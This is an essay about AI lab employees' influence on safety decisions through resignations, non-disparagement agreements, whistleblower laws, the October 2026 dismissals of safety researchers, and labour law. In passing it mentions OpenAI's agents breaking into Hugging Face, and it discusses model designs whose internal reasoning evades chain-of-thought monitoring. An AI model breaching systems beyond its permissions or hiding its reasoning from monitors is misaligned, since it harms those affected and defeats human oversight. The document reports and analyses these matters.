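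William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, wrote in his 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race* that a draft of the company's Preparedness Framework did not rule out releasing a model at the Critical level of risk. A senior executive asked whether there might be situations in which OpenAI would want to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to do so unless the company could first reduce the risk. They won the argument, but by the time Saunders wrote the essay, he and "many or all" of the people who had spoken up had left OpenAI.

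In September 2026 OpenAI judged that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical, were good enough to release it. Saunders's former allies might have agreed, but many or all of them were no longer at the company to argue for or against the release.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that executives who chose their words carefully for the press expressed the same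 fear in private.

Coxon also explained why people with such beliefs kept working. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they expected nobody else to act responsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report that translates the thread at length, he called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which might require a temporary ban on improving models.

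He released no documents and did not accuse Anthropic of any specific breach. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". In his interview with TIME, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he demanded that, at a minimum, the leading companies agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement.

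Coxon was therefore reporting what insiders believed, not what a company had done, so outsiders could test the claim only by hearing from other insiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who was also still at Anthropic and led another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

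The announcement had more than 90 million views within a day and over 150 million by 10 September. X counts views rather than people, so the audience was smaller, but still very large. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not. Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent scientist, had given a similar warning when he left Google in 2023.

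Part of the answer is probably that Coxon had built the capabilities he was warning about, whereas many earlier critics had worked on safety. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the post as publicity for the company's coming stock-market listing. He still owned OpenAI shares, and a public panic could only lower their value. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, and on the day he resigned OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Hubinger and Marks then made it difficult to treat him as a lone eccentric.

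The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called one resignation post "sanctimonious doomer posting", and a reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

The message was familiar within the labs. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed the post in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six people told The New York Times that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

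### What the companies changed

Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, he added that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but criticising the industry as a whole. That description favoured Anthropic, since Coxon had named the company and written that it was not acting responsibly.

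On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that, first, each company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's; second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace; and third, governments seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported the proposal.

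Having an outside evaluator work permanently inside a lab is a real change, because it lets someone other than staff see how the company trains its models. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November, but it is hard to credit Coxon with this. Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster AI progress since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in. METR had been inside Anthropic since mid-August, and Altman wrote that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. The resignation probably affected when the announcements came and how much attention they received, and it gave staff who already wanted a slowdown an occasion to ask for one.

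Neither company accepted Coxon's minimum demand. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in his November follow-up he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He did propose legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is close to what Coxon wanted but depends on Congress. Executives also feared that a direct agreement between the labs to slow down would break antitrust law. Anthropic's stock-market listing went ahead. On the day of Coxon's announcement, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training on 28 August a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

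Politicians reacted faster than they had to the July letter. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, called for investigations into the technology. President Trump instead said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### Quieter departures

Other people left the same two companies in 2026 with much less visible effect. In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. PC Gamer reported that his letter warned that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI and bioweapons. He praised the company and planned to study poetry. Sharma had made no demands for Anthropic's executives to accept or refuse. That same month, they dropped the company's pledge to pause training.

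Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her reasons in a New York Times essay. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that an advertising business built on this information would come to manipulate them, as she thought Facebook's had manipulated its users. She suggested other ways to pay for free access. But OpenAI had begun testing the advertisements on the day she left, so her readers learned of her objection after executives had made the decision, and the tests continued.

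David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn and wrote an essay for The Atlantic. He argued that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that the inevitable failures were becoming too dangerous. He thought AI firms should run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy and slow planning, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). OpenAI published a fuller account of its safety system in November, but nothing public connects it to Robinson. Because his job had been to tell outsiders about the company's safety work, his exit also left somebody else to decide how frank those reports will be.

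Neither these three exits nor the four from Google over military work visibly changed a decision. Some effects could be hard to see, for instance if a good candidate read Robinson's essay and took another job. A company would notice this only after it happened many times.

### The departure that created a rival

The most consequential exit from an AI company was that of Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI together and started the company in 2021. They took a great deal of skill with them and used it to compete with OpenAI. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, said he wanted to build the technology carefully and show that a careful company could succeed, so that others would have to match it, which he calls a "race to the top".

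There is some evidence that leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic worked. Anthropic gave unhappy OpenAI staff somewhere to go, including Jan Leike after the Superalignment team failed, and the fear of losing people to Anthropic helped OpenAI's employees influence Brockman over his political donations. Google's staff could point to Anthropic as a competitor that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

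Yet the founders also added another fast competitor. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as one towards better practice, which is not worthwhile if the best practice is still inadequate. By 2026 staff at each company could cite the other as a reason not to slow down. Coxon told Axios that he had sometimes seen "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" used to justify pressing on.

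Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved if Anthropic's founders had stayed, or whether they would have restrained it. As a more practical test, Saunders argues that anyone who races because a rival would be worse should write down the conditions under which they would stop and have a plan for stopping. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade him, and the company has given up the pledge that came closest to such a condition.

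### Whether to stay

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, published an open letter in Transformer to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", urging those who put safety first to leave the frontier labs (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. He admitted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and said he was not judging those who stayed. He could also offer an alternative, because LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, was looking for staff and had just received commitments of more than $200m from Canada and Germany.

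The usual reply to calls to resign is older than the letter. When a post on the forum LessWrong, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, begged researchers to quit, a commenter warned that less careful people might replace them. The commenter thought it was better to stay and be ready for the day when many lab workers would try to convince their bosses to pause.

The argument for staying because a replacement might be less cautious is fairly weak for people like Coxon, who make models more capable. A pretraining researcher has few chances to act on private caution, and Anthropic was hiring so fast that his departure can hardly have slowed it. Whether he stayed or left therefore made little difference to the models. By leaving, he at least informed the public, although people will learn less from each further warning of the same kind.

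Safety researchers face a harder choice, and Bengio's point about shipping matters most here. Suppose a new model would carry 10 units of risk if released as is, and a safety researcher's fix would cut this to 6. If the company would release the model either way, the researcher reduces the risk by 4 units by staying. But if the company would hold back an unfixed model half the time and always release a fixed one, the expected risk is 5 without the fix and 6 with it, so the researcher slightly increases the risk by staying. The expected risk is the same with or without the fix when the chance of holding back an unfixed model is 40%.

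OpenAI delayed Astra until it was satisfied with the safeguards, which supports Bengio's advice by showing that a lab will sometimes wait for a fix. However, OpenAI knew to wait only because its specialists had found the danger. If the people who test models left, the company might see no reason to delay a release. Bengio's advice is therefore better suited to researchers who fix models than to those who test them, although many safety staff do both.

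The argument for staying is weakest on influence, because staying to restrain a company works only if executives listen, and Saunders left because he felt they ignored him. The day the LessWrong commenter was waiting for arguably came in September 2026, when staff at several labs asked their executives for a pause. The staff got evaluators and a promise of pacing instead. Later that month OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns, so researchers who had stayed could affect a particular release even though they had not stopped the race.

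Many of the people who stay may not be trying to influence company decisions. Coxon found that his colleagues broadly agreed about the risks, but he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Two days after Coxon left, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who kept their jobs to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". If enough of them use it, they could make the threat that Coxon could not make alone.

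People can deceive themselves in making either choice. Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees rich, and Bengio admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Saunders recommends watching for warning signs: managers withhold information from you, you lose access to the people with power, or bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks leaving is the safest default when these signs appear. Someone who lists them before taking the job will find them harder to explain away later.

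Joe Benton took a middle course. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. At METR he can use what he learned inside a lab without depending on one for his job. But evaluators still need the companies' permission for access, and a company can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with its redactions.

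## Going outside the company: secrecy agreements, whistleblower law and dismissal

An evaluator such as METR can examine only what a company shows it, so it relies on staff who know where the problems are. Regulators, courts and reporters also rely on them, and some have powers that staff lack. An attorney general can block a company's restructuring, and a judge can order it to hand over documents. Newspaper reporting can make executives reopen a question they had closed, as The Guardian's did at Microsoft in 2025.

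Informing outsiders may take only one well-informed person, which avoids the main difficulty of a strike or a mass resignation. Companies restrict such disclosures with confidentiality agreements, conditions on shares and the threat of dismissal. They have real secrets to protect, but the same rules can hide a safety problem from outsiders.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter from members of Congress, who cited The New York Times. OpenAI did not mention the warnings in August, when it answered an earlier letter about its security from one of the same politicians.

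### The agreements that silenced OpenAI's leavers

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised never to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life and forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI.

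The threat was unusually strong because employees had already earned these shares and may have counted on them for a house or a pension. The secrecy clause also kept resistance from spreading, because people who signed could not warn the next person to leave, and nobody could find out whether anyone had ever refused. In Granovetter's terms, an employee who would have refused after seeing one other person refuse never saw that happen.

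Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7m to $2m, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he was not sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still limited what he could disclose.

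Kokotajlo revealed what his refusal had cost him in a comment on LessWrong on 11 May. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms of the exit agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Altman promised that the company would not cancel anybody's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Altman apologised and said he had not known that OpenAI could take back shares. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions.

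OpenAI gave up little by retreating. It said it had never cancelled any vested shares, so it lost a threat rather than money, and keeping the threat would have put off the recruits it was competing for. It is hard to tell how many people the change freed to speak. By one estimate on LessWrong, more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but only five have disclosed that OpenAI released them, and the others may have had nothing to add.

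Kokotajlo's refusal also affected Anthropic, which had similar terms in its severance agreements. That July, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones. But these changes were voluntary, and other labs could still write the same clause.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

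OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google did not respond to reporters. That October OpenAI published a policy that forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI doubts that the promise is legally binding, and finds it unclear whether the people who handle complaints are independent of OpenAI's lawyers and executives.

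Some OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley asked the company about this in August 2024, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). His letter also cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of the GPT-4 Omni model to meet a release date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful. No SEC action has been announced.

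The rushed test was arguably more serious for the public, but at most it had broken a voluntary pledge to the White House. The whistleblowers had grounds to report the contracts, because securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from going to the SEC.

### An appeal to two attorneys general

In April 2025 nine former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, joined more than 20 academics and other experts in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would remove its business from the control of its non-profit. The signatories argued that this would betray the charity's purpose and end the two officials' power to oversee the company. They asked the officials to halt the plan, demand more information and keep the non-profit in control.

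The timing favoured them, because OpenAI needed both attorneys general to approve the plan and had to finish by the end of the year to receive all of a $40bn investment (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). A long investigation could have cost the company billions even if the plan was eventually approved. OpenAI replied that its non-profit would emerge stronger and remarked that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic. The organisers answered that none of the letter's ex-OpenAI signatories did.

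Twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, which it said it had decided after talks with both attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead on that basis in October 2025, with the safety promises that protect Kolter's committee. The signatories won their main demand but perhaps gained less than they had hoped, because nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company when the change took effect.

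Former staff deserve only part of the credit. A coalition of charities and labour groups had petitioned California's attorney general two weeks earlier, and Musk was suing over the same plan. But the plan was a larger matter than most staff campaigns have addressed, and the former employees needed neither scarce skills nor a threat to leave. They could not have stopped it themselves, so they took their case to people who could. OpenAI could not fire them because they had already left, and its retreat in 2024 had made it much harder for the company to threaten their shares.

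### What the law protects

Few decisions at a lab need an attorney general's approval. Staff who want to report anything else must rely on whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish people for certain disclosures. Most such laws in the US protect only people who report lawbreaking. Three newer measures cover AI directly, though the third is a bill that Congress has not passed.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, through the Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
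|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill, not passed |
| Who | Safety staff; other employees only for breaches of the act; no contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security gaps that could allow theft of advanced AI; breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a specific danger |
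| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, company investigators | The employer or public authorities; the press in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Set by each country; includes compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

Under SB 53, every employee of a frontier developer may report a breach of the act, but only "covered employees" may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. These are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the boundary of this group ambiguous. The group clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include an engineer who notices something alarming while speeding up a training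 run.

The danger also has to be very large. *California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

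California bars developers from adopting or enforcing contracts that prevent these disclosures, according to the National Law Review. Today, OpenAI's old exit agreement could not lawfully stop a safety employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. The ban does not cover criticism in general, so a company could still try to pay employees to stay silent on other matters.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They have to give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and send officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The company does not have to send the summary to an officer or director the concern is about, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on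 Whistleblower Protections*. The channel gives safety staff a route to the board that does not depend on a sympathetic manager. But OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about two months, so with quarterly summaries, directors could have read about a concern with that model after its successor was already out.

An employee who sues must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employer can nearly always find another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue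 in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like hers.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities, and the employer has to justify any later dismissal. They may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. The act also requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so skimping on safety tests could be a reportable breach in the EU, while in America it might break only a promise. The directive mainly helps people who work in EU countries, and most frontier researchers don't. DeepMind's London staff rely on British law, which has long protected reports of danger to health or safety even when no one has broken a law.

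The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Grassley introduced with senators from both parties, would go further than ordinary American law by protecting people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could not waive these rights by contract, including by agreeing to private arbitration. They would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the employer to federal court for a jury trial if there was no decision within 180 days.

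Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that one objection can stop. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by early January, the new Congress will have to start again. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It is unclear whether SB 53's protections for employees would survive.

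These laws do more to protect employees than to change company decisions. By the time a court awards back pay, the model has been on sale for a year or two. The penalties are also too small to deter a large company. California's legislators cut the maximum civil penalty under SB 53 from $10m to $1m, less than the average OpenAI employee received in shares in 2025.

### A worry that breaks no law

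Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco helps design a new model that does more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. She thinks the company will lose its best way to notice if the model is deceiving people. No American law requires a model's reasoning to be readable.

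If she writes to California's attorney general, SB 53 probably won't protect her. She designs models, so she is unlikely to count as a covered employee, and she has no breach to report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, so she would have a breach to report if her company had promised readable reasoning in its plan and then broken that promise, though executives can rewrite the plan.

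A colleague whose job is to assess risk could send the same letter with some protection. He would need reasonable cause to believe that the design created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, which is hard to show for a change that only makes other problems harder to find. The federal bill would also cover the engineer, but both would still have to identify a specific danger. None of these American measures would protect either of them for telling a reporter or an independent evaluator such as METR.

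### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been pressing this concern and who would have been among the hardest to replace. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about reading models' chains of thought, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularized.

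Neither side disputes the outline. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new design that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the app Signal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

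OpenAI said publicly that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers say they were not the source of the leak and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt specifically denies giving any to The Information.

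Each researcher also gives a separate account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. By her account, she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

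OpenAI and the dismissed researchers also disagree about the motive. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext, and Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

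Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not identified the information or the policies. It may have good reasons, since an employer that publishes evidence against former staff risks a lawsuit and could reveal the secret it was protecting. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts this but sees the company's record as a reason for doubt. The disappearing messages don't help either side, since they could have hidden a leak or contained evidence that cleared the researchers. Korbak says the setting is normal security practice in Silicon Valley.

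The company's worry about leaks was genuine and predated October. Rivals would pay a great deal for the design of a leading model, and publicity can also hurt safety. The researchers complained that the article in The Information had undermined their effort to keep companies from adopting designs that nobody can monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the rules were at fault. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was making its policies as it went along.

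If so, executives could decide afterwards where the limit had been. Grossman and Hart would call this a residual right of control, which is awkward when the employee's task is to inform an auditor. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while Glaese, OpenAI's safety vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Anthropic set a clearer limit that month by telling its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in categories such as model architectures.

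The law would probably not have protected the researchers' contacts with outsiders, because METR and Greenblatt are not on SB 53's list of people to whom staff may report. Their internal warnings might qualify for protection if the researchers reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring created a specific danger of catastrophe. They could then argue that those warnings contributed to the dismissals, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. In a lawsuit, their objections to managers might matter more than the Signal chats.

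Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang warned those who remained that "you could be next, without being told why". Both accounts come from people OpenAI dismissed. Current employees have said almost nothing publicly, which could reflect fear or agreement with the company. Staff did not stop talking altogether, since the Axios report on unreleased models, which drew on many anonymous sources, appeared less than eight weeks later. Fear may have pushed staff towards anonymity more than it silenced them, but an anonymous source who can alert the public still can't sit with an evaluator and explain a log file.

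OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to keep outside evaluators inside the company, preserve the ability to monitor models, and let staff talk openly with safety groups. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with evaluators from METR and Redwood, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings. Agreeing required little of OpenAI, and it did not offer to take the researchers back.

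According to Constantin, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and sending 11 sets of questions. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Altman was not obliged to answer. From January, Democrats will control the committees that can demand documents and testimony, and former employees may then be able to tell Congress what they could not safely tell a reporter.

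### Google and Project Nimbus

In April 2024, Google employees occupied parts of its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of the cloud business. They wanted Google to drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn Israeli contract that it shares with Amazon. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people within two days and about 50 within a week. The dismissals had little to do with secrets, since the contract was public knowledge.

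Google said that everyone it dismissed had directly taken part in disrupting its offices. No Tech for Apartheid, the group that organised the protest, said that some had only been standing nearby. It was already clear that Google would not tolerate people refusing to leave an executive's office, so the dispute was about who had taken part. Microsoft made similar dismissals the next year.

The dismissals did Google little harm. Alphabet lost fewer than one in 3,000 of its roughly 180,000 employees, and it kept the contract. Occupying an office draws attention, but it gives regulators and customers no new facts, and whistleblower laws don't protect it. The dismissed workers instead complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees who act together, and argued that Google had punished them for a protest about their own working conditions.

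## Unions and labour law

Google's dismissed workers have to show that their protest was about their own working conditions, although it targeted a customer. Occupying an office weakens their case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer may dismiss workers who seize its premises. An American engineer who signs a petition, or stops work and stays at home, has a stronger case, but only for some demands.

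### Acting together without a union

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form unions, bargain through them, and take part in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Concerted activity means employees acting together over their working conditions, with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists walked out of an unheated workshop on a bitterly cold day, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were illegal, even though the men had no union and had not made a formal demand before leaving.

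US labour law does not protect employee action on causes too remote from the job. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld employees' right to hand out a newsletter about the minimum wage, a policy their employer did not control. But it added that at some point the link to employees' interests as employees becomes too weak for protection.

Staff can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. In 1953, the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians in North Carolina for disloyalty. During a contract dispute with their station, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and did not mention the dispute. Researchers who publicly call their employer's model dangerous run a similar risk, and they would be safer if the statement also complained about understaffed test teams.

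The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, protects strikers only if they stop work altogether, not if they refuse part of their job while drawing full pay. Even a clear violation by an employer costs it little, because the Board can order it to take the worker back and make up lost pay but can't fine it.

### What a company has to bargain over

If a union wins a secret ballot or the employer recognises it voluntarily, the employer must negotiate with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects of bargaining. Neither side has to agree to anything. Computing is among the least unionised kinds of work in the United States. About 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% of workers overall, according to official figures cited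 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), a manufacturer insisted that any contract require employees to vote on its final offer before striking. The Supreme Court held that this clause concerned the employees' dealings with their union, not their working conditions, so the company could propose it but could not make the whole agreement depend on it. Unions must follow the same rule. A union of AI researchers could ask for a ban on military contracts, and the company could choose to discuss it, but the union could not lawfully hold up a pay agreement to get it.

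Six years later, in *Fibreboard*, the Court held that a company should have bargained with its union before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion to limit the ruling's scope. He thought companies had no duty to bargain over decisions "which lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery, even when people lost their jobs as a result.

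In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain with a union over ending its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over fees, though it did have to bargain over the effects on the workers it dismissed, such as severance pay. Bargaining over such a decision is compulsory only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court listed "product type and design" among the choices that affect jobs only indirectly. Two years earlier, it had required Ford to bargain over food prices in its factory canteens and vending machines. A union of AI researchers could therefore make a company bargain over canteen prices, but not over a model's design or who buys it.

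### Researchers who count as managers

The US National Labor Relations Act does not cover supervisors. It defines a supervisor as someone who uses independent judgement in exercising authority over other employees in any of twelve matters, including hiring, assigning work, promoting and disciplining. Recommending such steps also counts if the company generally follows the advice. The National Labor Relations Board has treated people as supervisors when they spent as little as 10 to 15% of their time on these duties. A research lead who decides who works on which experiment may well be a supervisor, even if she spends most of the week writing code.

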